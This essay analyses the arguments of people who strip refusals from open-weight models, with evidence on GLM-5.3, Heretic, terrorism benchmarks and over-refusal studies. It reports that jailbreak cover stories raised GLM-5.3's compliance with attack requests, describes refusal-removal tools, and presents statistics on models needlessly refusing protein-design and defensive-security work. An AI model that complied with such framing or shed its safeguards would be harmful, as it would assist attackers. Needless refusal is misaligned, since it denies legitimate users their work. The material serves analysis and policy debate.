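These abilities were in the model that Z.ai published, before anyone modified it. The Anthropic team also tested how easily its refusals could be bypassed, in a simulation with 50 trials of each approach. GLM-5.3 refused direct requests to attack a critical system. It complied in 64% of trials when given a cover story, and in 92% with another trick, which is simple but requires more control over the model than Claude's customers have. The modified version complied every time. Modification therefore gave a skilled attacker little extra help, but it would make much more difference to someone who simply asks and gives up when the model refuses.

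Fasano and colleagues report that none of these attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic sells those models, and Vonk, who usually argues for running AI on one's own computer, warns readers not to take the result as proof that closed models are better. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders, which is the strongest part of the tool argument. But that argument is a reason to weigh the good uses against the bad, and Weidmann stops at "That's it" without weighing them.

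### Information that is already public

The second half of Weidmann's comparison, that a model merely retrieves information, suggests that a modified model can do little harm because anyone could look up the answers. The premise is that information a person could find in principle is as useful as what a model puts together for them.

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, published a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which tested this premise. Its staff put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. They also searched the web for the same information, collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded the difference between that and the models' answers.

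Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what a search would have produced. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went further than public sources, and nine produced accurate material that someone could act on. The claim that models only provide what a search would find is therefore false as a general rule. A search also could not have found the browser flaws that GLM-5.3 discovered, because nobody knew about them.

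The claim is stronger for the questions most people ask. Someone curious about how a bomb works can read an encyclopedia, so a model mostly saves them time. The pilot also graded written answers without testing whether an amateur could follow them.

Tech Against Terrorism replies that it is a mistake to look for one decisive piece of information, because small amounts of help and encouragement add up over a long conversation. The terrorism researcher Samuel Hunter raised a similar worry with WYSU after seeing modified models respond to bomb plans with cheerful praise, which an encyclopedia does not offer. It is unknown how often such praise changes what anyone does, and unmodified chatbots can also be too agreeable.

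Makers who use this argument also have a consistency problem. They usually say that modified models are valuable to honest users, partly because asking a model is quicker and easier than searching, but the same would be true for dishonest users. A maker can avoid this problem by pointing to benefits unrelated to dangerous information, such as help with violent fiction, but then it is unclear why the model has to answer questions about weapons.

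The same pilot supports a better argument for the makers, however. All but two of the 27 models still had their safeguards, and many of them helped anyway. Only 57% of the answers were full refusals, and in another 15% the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers cited research instead of an openly harmful purpose, although the technical content was the same. If safeguards are this weak, a maker can fairly ask how much harm comes from removing them.

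The two remaining models help answer that. Both were modified versions that anyone could download, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each of the 27 models received the same number of requests, the 25 with safeguards would have given something other than a full refusal about 39% of the time (27 × 43%, minus the two modified models' share, divided by 25). Removing safeguards would then have more than doubled compliance. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which used different requests and models, found a larger jump, from 19% to 80%.

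The averages combine subjects with very different results. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about planning and avoiding detection. Removing safeguards therefore makes much more difference for explosives, where one success could kill many people, than for subjects where the models were already helping. Developers seem to have concentrated their safeguards on the questions they expected.

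Both estimates probably exaggerate the effect on determined people. The testers asked each question only once and did not try to persuade a model that refused. Anthropic's trials with GLM-5.3 suggest that someone prepared to rephrase a request would have got more out of the models with safeguards. The testers also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on their list.

### The user's responsibility

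Makers of modified models commonly tell people in the model card to use the model responsibly, and disclaim liability for what they do with it. Hartford's essay ends much the same way. These disclaimers are partly right, because someone who uses a model to commit fraud is guilty of the fraud and should get most of the blame.

The disclaimers depend on the idea that responsibility passes entirely from maker to user, leaving the maker with none. People do not normally think about responsibility this way. A bar owner who keeps serving a drunk customer with car keys on the table is partly to blame if the customer drives and crashes. People usually judge a supplier's responsibility by how likely the harm was, whether the supplier could foresee it, and how hard it would have been to prevent. A disclaimer counts slightly against the maker on foresight, because warning against a misuse shows that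 the maker had thought of it.

The disclaimers are also written as if the person who reads the model card will be the person who uses the model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the 2025 study of cybercrime by Lin and colleagues, shows that this is often untrue. It examined 188 AI applications on the web and found that 52 of them ran on "uncensored" models, based on 98 open models. These applications sold erotic roleplay, unrestricted chat and help with hacking, among other things. One of them, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Those customers had no reason to read a model card on Hugging Face or to know which model they were using.

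The businesses used at least 25.5% of the open models behind their applications in ways that broke the models' licences. Anonymous downloaders are harder to hold to an agreement than a business with a website and paying customers, so they are unlikely to take more notice of a request to be responsible. The figure counts licence breaches, which do not always cause harm. For example, a company that charges for a model licensed only for research breaks the licence but may not hurt anyone.

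Lin and colleagues also examined three underground forums and found 32 listings involving "uncensored" models. Experienced members taught newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for the chatbots that criminals sell to each other. That is a small number of listings, but a warning on a model card will not restrain people like these. When a warning is the maker's only precaution, it mostly affects users who were already unlikely to misuse the model.

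The study's title overstates its findings about crime. It counts sexual roleplay and storytelling among the "cybercriminal" uses, although much of that is legal between adults in many countries. Some of its 11,598 "uncensored" models never had safeguards to remove, including the most popular one, an early model from the French company Mistral with over 19 million downloads. The study is good evidence that models spread far beyond the people who publish them, but much weaker evidence that modifying them causes crime.

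With so many people involved, each can blame somebody else. The developer says it trained the model to refuse, the maker of the stripped version blames the user, and the redistributor says it only converted a file. Bandura described this spreading of responsibility long before anyone shared AI models. A dispute of this kind has already arisen over GLM-5.3. Anthropic's team wrote that the model was released without meaningful safeguards. Vonk notes that Z.ai says it held the weights back for two weeks to finish safety work, and that both statements may be true, since people could remove whatever refusals the company had added. Vonk calls whoever removes those refusals and publishes the result "a third party answerable to no one".

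Publishing a model is also harder to undo than using one. A third of the "uncensored" models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face had spread to five other hosting sites. A maker who regrets publishing a model cannot get those copies back, while a user can just delete the file. Makers therefore have more reason than users to think carefully before they act.

A maker who took users' responsibility seriously could at least try to find out who they were. Stokel-Walker found a modified GLM-5.3 whose maker requires people to accept conditions before downloading it, which is more than most do. However, accepting conditions doesn't show what a person intends to do, and the same maker had advertised another version "for offensive cyber" until Hugging Face took it down in October 2026. Recommending a model for attacks makes requests to use it responsibly less convincing.

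### Somebody else would have done it

According to the argument from replaceability, one maker's restraint is pointless because others will release an equivalent model. A calculation with invented numbers shows when this is correct.

Suppose 10,000 people would download a maker's model, and one in 1,000 would use it to do harm they could not otherwise have done. Publishing the model then leads to 10 harmful uses. If there is a 95% chance that somebody else would promptly release an equivalent, withholding the model prevents 10 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.5 harmful uses on average. If the chance is only 50%, withholding it prevents five. The argument that somebody else would release it anyway depends almost entirely on that percentage, and makers who use the argument rarely say how they know the percentage.

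For well-known models the percentage is probably high. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared within days of its release. According to WYSU, Heretic can modify a small model in a few minutes on an ordinary machine, so almost anyone could do it instead. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to modify it, and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Such sums would stop most hobbyists, though not a criminal gang, so there may be few people ready to replace a maker who works on models of that size.

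How replaceable a maker is also depends on who would use the model. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that there is a gap between doing so and making the results available to everyone. A maker who abstains does not hinder those criminals, but might greatly hinder less capable ones who would only ever download a finished model, if no one else published it.

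Criminals also have alternatives to modified models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes an attacker who used two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, against at least 14 companies. Uren reports that open-weight models made experts faster but did not run whole campaigns. That may already have changed with GLM-5.3, a more capable model that came out two months later. Closed models are also stronger. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. A criminal who can trick a closed model may therefore prefer it, though its owner may notice and close the account.

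The argument has a more basic problem when everyone uses it. Suppose 20 makers are each ready to modify the same model. Each can truthfully say that holding back would change nothing, because 19 others are ready to do it. Yet if all 20 hold back, the modified model never appears and the 10 harmful uses never happen. The argument therefore excuses each maker for something they cause together. People who judge an act only by the difference it makes may accept that result. Many others think it is wrong to take part in a harm even if it would have happened anyway, just as a burglar is still to blame when a second burglar would have robbed the same house.

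Makers who argue that somebody else would have released an equivalent model also undercut their claim to be helping honest users. If they are right, novelists and security testers would have had such a model anyway, and the makers deserve as little credit for the benefits as blame for the harm.

Someone who publishes a tool for modifying models is in a different position, because a tool can change how many people make modified models. 10a Labs counted about 89 new modified models per month before Heretic's release and about 338 per month afterwards. The difference of 249 per month amounts to about 1,100 extra models over the four and a half months after the release. Even if somebody else would have released an equally simple tool three months later, making Weidmann replaceable in the long run, Heretic would still have brought forward the creation of up to about 750 models (3 × 249).

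These are upper estimates, since Heretic does not account for the whole rise. Harm also does not rise in proportion to the number of models, because the tenth modified version of the same Qwen model gives a criminal almost nothing that the first did not. Heretic's more important effect may be that people could modify a new model as soon as it came out, without waiting for a specialist. This makes the argument from replaceability truer for every other maker, because anyone can use the tool, so each user is easy to replace.

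### What nobody has measured

No study has compared the harm that modified models cause with the harm that would have occurred without them. Researchers have counted models, applications and compliant answers, but they have not counted victims.

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of plots and attacks in which someone used AI for practical help. By July 2026 it held more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The total covers all kinds of AI tools and does not show how many of the people involved used a modified model or would have gone ahead without one. Some used ordinary chatbots, and WYSU notes that people have planned mass violence with popular products whose guardrails were in place.

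*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The absence of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims of cyberattacks usually cannot tell which model wrote the code. Court cases take months or years to appear, and a model that runs offline leaves no records with any company.

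Researchers could narrow the gap without waiting for a disaster. They could give volunteers harmless tasks that require similar skills to harmful ones, with one group using only a search engine, another using a model with safeguards, and a third using the same model with its safeguards removed. Comparing the first two groups would test the claim that the information is already available, and comparing the last two would show what removing the safeguards added. To learn about actual crime, researchers would need police to record which models they find on seized computers.

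## The charge of censorship: turning the accusation on AI companies

When makers call refusals "censorship", they move the discussion from what they published to who wrote the rules. Someone asks a maker why they released a model that will help with a scam, and the maker replies that a handful of companies should not decide what people may ask. Sykes and Matza call this condemning the condemners. The reply may be true, but it doesn't answer the question, because the model could do harm even if the companies have no right to set the rules.

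In ordinary use, censorship means that someone with power over others, usually a government, stops them from publishing or reading something. Makers use the word more loosely and call a model "uncensored" if it does not refuse. A chatbot that declines to write a phishing email does not stop anyone from writing one, so a refusal is not censorship in the ordinary sense. Some people count any training that steers a model's answers as censorship, but that definition would include training a model to be polite and keep to the subject, which hardly anyone calls censorship.

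People other than the makers also use the word "censorship". After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a closed model, in June 2026, a Russian security news site ran Antipov (2026), *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру. «Восставшая из пепла» Claude Fable 5 разочаровала пользователей*. The headline says that users waited for a breakthrough and got censorship. The complaint is that the model blocked programmers' requests that posed no real threat.

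That is one of three complaints that people call censorship. The others are that models carry the values of one culture or party, and that a few companies decide for everyone. Each complaint has different evidence and different implications.

### Refusing harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model requests that look dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and counting how many it refuses. The method goes back to XSTest, which used 250 handwritten prompts. OR-Bench extended it to 80,000 prompts.

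Current models rarely fail the older test, XSTest. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through several sets of prompts designed to provoke needless refusals, and counted a refusal only when two AI judges from other companies agreed on it. The models declined between 0.4% and 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, and between 15% and 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer set designed to be harder. Because both sets were written to provoke needless refusals, neither range shows how often ordinary users meet them.

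AI models seldom refuse ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four closed models in nine languages and collected 3,600 answers from each. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. GPT-4o refused none of the English questions but 2% of those in Zulu, so the few needless refusals mostly affected people with fewer alternatives in their own language.

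Specialists have a much stronger complaint. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein design, a routine part of drug research. The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had run into refusals themselves. They wrote 47 tasks, each in three versions that differed only in the protein involved. The harmless version used an ordinary human protein, and the most sensitive version used a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. Another 15 requests openly asked for something harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose, to check whether a model would refuse anything at all.

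| Model | Weights | Refused harmless version | Refused openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 57.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 3.8% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 3.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | Open | 2.6% | 48.0% |
| GLM-5 | Open | 0.4% | 73.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open | 0.4% | 1.3% |
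| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 0.0% | 1.3% |

A biologist who used Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 had good reason to be annoyed. In one test, it refused three-quarters of the harmless requests, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, refused a third. Both refused every request about the most dangerous proteins, so the extra refusals did not improve safety on this test.

The table offers much less support for the case made by people who modify open-weight models. Every open-weight model in the test except Kimi K2.6 refused 6% or less of the harmless requests. Removing GLM-5's refusals would give a biologist about four more answers per thousand harmless requests, but the model would also stop refusing the roughly 730 in every thousand openly harmful requests that it now refuses. A biologist would gain a great deal from the same change to Kimi K2.6, while Llama 3.3 has almost no refusals to remove. These figures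 all concern protein design, and the balance could be different in fiction or security work.

Security is the other field where refusals obstruct legitimate work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer networks against professional attackers. All were for defence, and AI models refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack.

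The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised and 11.6% of those in which they did not. When the researchers removed the mention of authorisation from the first group of requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. A model can't check such a claim, and attackers make it too. That would justify ignoring the claim, but an honest defender should not be refused more often for making it.

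The study is limited because its models date from 2024 and because Campbell and colleagues counted vague or generic answers as refusals, which raises the refusal rates. Here too, the open-weight model, Llama 3.3, refused least, at 6.6% compared with 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The loudest complaints of 2026 were about Fable 5, and Anthropic has confirmed their substance. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. When a separate program called a classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to a less capable Claude model. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls the over-blocking a running joke and reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic did much the same with security. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company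 sets its classifiers to catch some requests it knows are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

No maker can remove these safeguards, because they run on the company's servers. They also cause a large share of what users experience as refusals. Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 1,584 of Jordan's 7,664 prompts, and in 794 of those cases, just over half, an outside filter had stopped the request. Someone who downloads an open-weight model avoids such filters even if the model is unmodified. The worst recent cases of over-refusal are therefore a good reason to use open-weight models, but a fairly weak reason to remove their refusals.

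### The values of one side

Hartford's complaint about American culture and liberal bias is about what models say when they do answer. Most measurements partly support it. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises earlier work, including a study that gave 11 political tests to 24 models and found most of them left of centre. In another study it cites, 76% of 43 models preferred the Democratic side in the 2024 American presidential race.

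The size of the lean depends heavily on how researchers ask. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models two political questionnaires and 1,540 questions from American opinion polls with known Democratic and Republican responses. All six leaned left on both questionnaires and on the poll questions. The models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70 to 77% of the 500 poll questions that divided the parties most.

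Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence in which the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, and the share of answers closer to the Democrats' dropped to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. When the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to between 85% and 93%. One explanation is that the models already answer as if the questioner leans left. When asked who was probably posing such questions, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic, and 75% of the time they picked the Democratic answer as the one this person probably wanted. Such self-reports are weak evidence of what drives a model's answers, but the measured shift does not depend on them.

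A conservative who says models lean left is right about the default answers, but may get conservative answers from the same model after mentioning their politics. Tailoring answers to each user's presumed views is hardly neutral, but it is a different fault from imposing one party's values on everyone.

Most of the models in these studies are closed. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages and 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and format all changed the results considerably. The single questionnaire score that people usually quote in these arguments could therefore have come out quite differently.

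Even a firmly established political lean would be a weak reason to remove safeguards. The lean shows up in the answers a model gives, and removing refusals only adds answers to questions it used to decline. A model that favours Democratic positions on taxes will presumably still favour them once its refusals are gone. Anyone who wants to change that has to retrain the model on other opinions, which gives it a new slant of their choosing.

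The exception is a model that refuses to discuss politics at all. Weidener and colleagues cite research by Pan and Xu, who found that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese far more often than models from elsewhere. The Chinese state restricts what people may publish on such subjects, so "censorship" here is close to its ordinary meaning, and removing the refusals addresses the complaint. The search company Perplexity gave this reason for altering a DeepSeek model and releasing it as R1 1776. A maker would need a different argument to justify removing refusals to questions about ransomware.

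### Who writes the rules

Weidmann's complaint to NPR, in the report that WYSU carried, was that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which "creates a stifling intellectual climate". This is an objection to who holds the authority, and it would stand even if every refusal were sensible. (Weidmann's wider worry about the concentration of power belongs to the hacker ethic, which the next section examines.)

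There is a good case for the charge. Companies write the rules for models that very large numbers of people use, and those people did not choose the rule-writers, cannot remove them, and often cannot see the rules. Claude Fable 5 came out with safeguards that made it less capable for people building advanced AI systems, without telling them. According to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis and others called this "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised two days after the launch. Users can go elsewhere after a refusal, but they may never find out that they were given a deliberately worse answer.

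Refusals often come without reasons, too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals from GPT-4o that gave no explanation, and 72% of them were the same sentence. The open-weight Llama 3.1 models had their own stock sentences. Refusals from newer models include reasons more often, which helps because people can't challenge a rule they don't know.

When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules, it consulted experts inside and outside the company and invited users to comment. Many businesses consult less, but Anthropic still chose the experts. Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development afterwards. That may have been right, but a private company made the decision for researchers who had no vote.

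Defenders of the companies reply that anyone can decline a model they dislike, and that a business's decision about its own product is not state censorship. Much evidence supports the first reply. On the same harmless protein tasks, refusal rates ranged from zero to 91.5%, and models from American, Chinese and European developers were among those at the low end. Even for the most sensitive proteins, where the Claude models refused every time, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of the time. A handful of companies may write most of the rules, but their rules differ. The reply works less well for an employee whose firm has chosen the model, or for someone who needs the best model when only one company sells it.

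The reply is stronger still for open-weight models, because anyone can change them. Huo, NPR's reporter, took Weidmann's "entities" to be the big companies behind closed models. But Heretic alters open-weight models, whose developers have already given up control over how people use them, and has no effect on closed ones.

Events in June 2026 complicated the second reply. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on it, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone because it could not check nationalities quickly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, many weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon test. The company still worked with the government on a stricter classifier, which blocked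 the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

A programmer whose harmless request ran into that classifier in July was subject to a rule that a company had written under government pressure. This was still some way from banning a newspaper, because the rule concerned computer attacks rather than opinions. But the companies' defenders can no longer say that refusals are purely a private matter. Anthropic itself argues that strong regulation should set these rules and apply them equally to every leading developer. That would answer part of the complaint about accountability, because voters have some control over legislators, but it would also make "censorship" a more accurate word for any refusal the law required.

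If a lack of accountability makes the companies' rules illegitimate, as some makers argue, it also counts against the makers' own decision to publish a modified model. Whoever publishes one decides on other people's behalf that everyone who downloads it should get an answer to everything. No one elected the makers, many of them use pseudonyms, and the people a scammer might call with the model's help had no more say in its release than biologists had in Anthropic's rules.

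### Narrower rules, or none

Even if the complaint about needless refusals is entirely right, it is only a reason for models to stop refusing harmless requests, not to help with harmful ones. In the protein tests, Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the harmless tasks and all the openly harmful requests, which shows that a developer can separate the two reasonably well.

Anthropic made its own correction in this direction in August 2026, when it rewrote its biology rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier on them. This cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in its tests. The new rules allowed questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, but still blocked virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports another loosening on 1 September, with roughly 60% fewer security interventions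 per session for some users.

If Anthropic could remove 85% of the blocks through these changes and still consider the model safe, most of the original blocks had been stopping people who posed little danger. Anthropic says it knew this at the time, and that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary rule, but it also means the users who complained were right about their own requests.

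Developers are moving in different directions on refusals. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. That study tested for harmful answers, so fewer refusals are not necessarily an improvement. In the protein tests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused far more harmless requests than the version before it.

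If over-refusal drives people to modified models, demand for those models should fall when developers loosen their rules. Nobody appears to have measured whether this has happened. Counts of models on Hugging Face do not measure current demand, because they include every model still online and would keep rising even if interest halved. 10a Labs' monthly figures would be more useful, but they stop in March 2026, before Fable 5 came out.

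The existing evidence is anecdotal. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. That suggests needless refusals lose a developer business, though the customers may have gone to another large company. Wright thinks Abliteration is targeting developers annoyed by such safeguards, especially Anthropic's. Abliteration released its GLM-5.3 model after the August loosening, so it evidently still expected customers.

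Makers of stripped models can answer that it is up to developers to write narrower rules, and that users cannot remove only the bad ones. A novelist who downloads a model that refuses to write a murder scene cannot switch off only that refusal. The developer might take months to change it, or never do so. On this view, removing every safeguard is crude, but it is the only remedy an ordinary person has.

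This argument has some merit. The popular tools for removing safeguards suppress refusals in general, not by subject, so a novelist with little technical skill may well have to choose between a model that refuses too much and one that refuses nothing. For somebody working alone at home, the second choice is easy to defend.

This argument is less convincing from the people who remove the safeguards. Some of them retrain a model on examples they choose, and they could include fiction and network defence but leave out nerve agents. This would take more work than running an automatic tool, and the result would be imperfect. Even Abliteration, a business built on removing refusals, keeps the few refusals it wants. However, it may enforce them with a filter on its own servers, which a hobbyist who gives away files cannot do.

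The novelist could also try a different model, an option that the makers' answer leaves out. Refusal rates vary so much between developers that another open-weight model, with its safeguards intact, may already write the scene. The makers' answer is strongest when no such model will, and a maker could support that claim by listing on the model card the harmless requests that the original model refused. Other people could then check it, and the developer would have a list of things to fix.

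## The appeal to the hacker ethic

The complaint that a few companies control AI draws on values that programmers held long before chatbots existed. The people who first used the word "hacker" meant it as a compliment for somebody who loved working with computers and was good at it. Only later did it commonly mean a person who breaks into computers. In 1984 the journalist Steven Levy set out what these early hackers believed and called it the hacker ethic. Makers of modified models use much of the same language, whether or not they have read Levy. If they sincerely believe what they say, they may be following a competing morality rather than making an excuse.

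### Three founding texts

Levy wrote about students who programmed through the night at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), hobbyists who built their own computers, and young game programmers who learned on those machines. Baumgärtel (2014), in *The Five Commandments of Hackerdom*, asked Levy where the ethic came from. Levy replied that the three groups shared many beliefs they had never spelled out, and that he had turned them into rules. In slightly simplified form, they are:

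1. Access to computers, and to anything that might teach people how the world works, should be unlimited.
2. All information should be free.
3. People should mistrust authority and promote decentralization.
4. Hackers should judge each other by their hacking, not by degrees, age, race, sex or position.
5. People can create art and beauty on a computer.
6. Computers can change people's lives for the better.

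Some of the MIT students took the first rule literally and forced locks to reach the machines. The later edition of *Hackers* (Levy, 2010) describes a philosophy of getting hands on machines "at any cost", but to improve the machines and the world. Levy was an admiring outsider, and Inverse's *The Hacker Ethic*, an extract from a later book, finds his portrait somewhat romantic.

The second text is *The Conscience of a Hacker* (The Mentor, 1986), a short manifesto from a hacker magazine. Schneier (2026), in *1980s Hacker Manifesto*, quotes the text and identifies the writer as Loyd Blankenship. The Mentor wrote it shortly after being arrested, and its best-known line is "My crime is that of curiosity". It also contains some obvious neutralizations. The Mentor complains that the people who call hackers criminals build atomic bombs and wage wars, and that a service hackers use without paying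 would be very cheap if "profiteering gluttons" did not run it.

The third comes from the free software movement, which Richard Stallman founded after working among the MIT hackers. His essay *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* argues that if users do not control a program, its developer controls them through it. "Free" here means liberty, not price. Users should be free to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to share exact copies, and to share their changed versions. Stallman wants people to be able to tinker with a program so that it will "cease to do something you dislike", which describes removing a refusal well. He applies the same reasoning to other practical works, such as recipes and textbooks, so it seems to cover AI models too.

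### Several moralities under one name

A hacker called Acid Phreak told *Harper's* magazine in 1990 that "there is no one hacker ethic". The anthropologists Coleman and Golub (2008) largely agree. In *Hacker Practice*, they describe three overlapping moral traditions among American hackers, and compare hackers who move between them to people who speak several languages.

One hacker tradition, called crypto-freedom, uses encryption to protect individuals from governments and companies. A second, free software, centers on sharing knowledge. The third belongs to the hacker underground, where people enjoy getting past barriers for its own sake and do not necessarily claim to be improving the world. Coleman notes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Hackers, Liberalism, and Pleasure* that the underground gets most of the media attention.

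These traditions can conflict. Coleman and Golub recount that Stallman thought MIT's computers should have no passwords, and that when administrators imposed them, he urged users to leave theirs blank. The crypto-freedom hackers, by contrast, worked to keep information secret. A maker who appeals to "the hacker ethic" has therefore said little about which principles they hold. Hartford mixes the traditions when he defends uncensored models "for science and freedom and composability and sexy stories and the lulz", since "freedom" could come from Stallman and "the lulz" comes from the underground.

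### My machine should obey me

Hartford's "It's my computer, it should do what I want" resembles what The Mentor wrote in 1986 about discovering a computer: "It does what I want it to." The Mentor liked the machine because, unlike a teacher, it never disliked him or felt threatened by him, and any mistake it made was his own. A model that refuses a request and explains why the request is inappropriate behaves somewhat like the teachers he wanted to escape. This may be why some programmers find refusals so irritating, even when they could easily get the answer elsewhere.

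The website of Heretic, Weidmann's tool, promises models that "always follow your instructions" and invites visitors to "take control of the most important technology of our time". Weidmann released the tool under one of the free software movement's licences, so anyone may study, change and share it.

Stallman's principle strongly supports letting owners alter a model on their own machines, but it doesn't show that the developer wronged them by training the model to refuse. A developer who publishes the weights has already given users the means to change the model, and a refusal they can remove is closer to a default setting than to a lock. The principle is a much stronger objection to laws or licences that would forbid the change than to refusals.

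The hacker ethic also gives grounds for criticizing some businesses that sell compliant AI. Stallman objects to people doing their computing on someone else's server, because the operator then controls that computing. Customers of Abliteration's online service get an AI that refuses less, but they cannot inspect or alter it, and the company can change its rules at any time. By Stallman's standard, a hobbyist running an ordinary Qwen model at home, with its refusals intact, has more freedom than those customers.

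### Power for everyone, or only for the powerful

"There's too much power in AI," Weidmann told NPR in a report carried by WYSU. His main political argument was that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that "will lock in power structures forever".

The argument has a respectable precedent. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an amateur cryptographer, wrote PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their messages. As Coleman and Golub tell it, Zimmermann heard that the US Senate was considering a ban on cryptography and released the program quickly, hoping it would become too popular to outlaw. He argued that spies, arms dealers and big companies already had good encryption, while ordinary people mostly did not. The Cypherpunks, a group of privacy activists who formed the following year, added that nobody could shut down a widely dispersed system. Weidmann follows the same strategy in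 trying to keep Heretic available if hosting sites turn against modified models.

Weidmann was right that access is unequal. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, and a company that trains a model can use it internally without the refusals customers get. But removing refusals reduces this inequality only a little. PGP gave people with home computers encryption that was hard even for a government to break, but a modified model running on a laptop is far weaker than the best closed models. The strongest open models need data-centre hardware. The powerful can also download modified models, and they have more computers to run them on.

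Power is also unequal between a scammer and the person who answers the phone. A tool that makes individuals more capable may weaken a large company's power over them while strengthening a criminal's power over someone else. Weidmann considers only the first effect. His argument would be more persuasive if he had explained why wider access would, on balance, protect people with little power, as encryption fairly clearly does.

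The community that shares modified models is still fairly centralized, which is odd for people who mistrust central authority. Most downloads come from a handful of accounts, nearly everyone relies on one hosting site, and a single tool, Heretic, is used to make a large share of the new models. This concentration is largely an unplanned result of convenience, and free licences reduce its effect by letting others copy the tool and the models.

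### Skill and standing

Levy drew his fourth rule from how the MIT hackers treated Peter Deutsch, who was 12 or 13 when he turned up. Baumgärtel quotes Levy's recollection that they let Deutsch prove himself, while some distinguished professors failed to win respect because they did not hack well. Culture Digitally's *Keyword* (2016) introduces an essay in which Coleman names a related value, "craft autonomy", or the freedom to do technical work, as hackers' shared commitment.

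Makers of modified models judge skill by how well a model keeps its other abilities, which removing refusals can damage. *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares 12 altered versions of one Google model on 13 tasks to see how much ability each has kept. Heretic's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *p-e-w/heretic*, quotes satisfied users and points to tests in which its models "compare favorably" with those from competing tools. Makers also value speed. The law firm Akerman, in an alert about a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that Weidmann told the newspaper he had removed the guardrails from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

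These comparisons make it more likely that reputation is one of the makers' motives, because makers can compete over the results and win publicly. They do not prove it, because the comparisons are also useful to anyone choosing a model.

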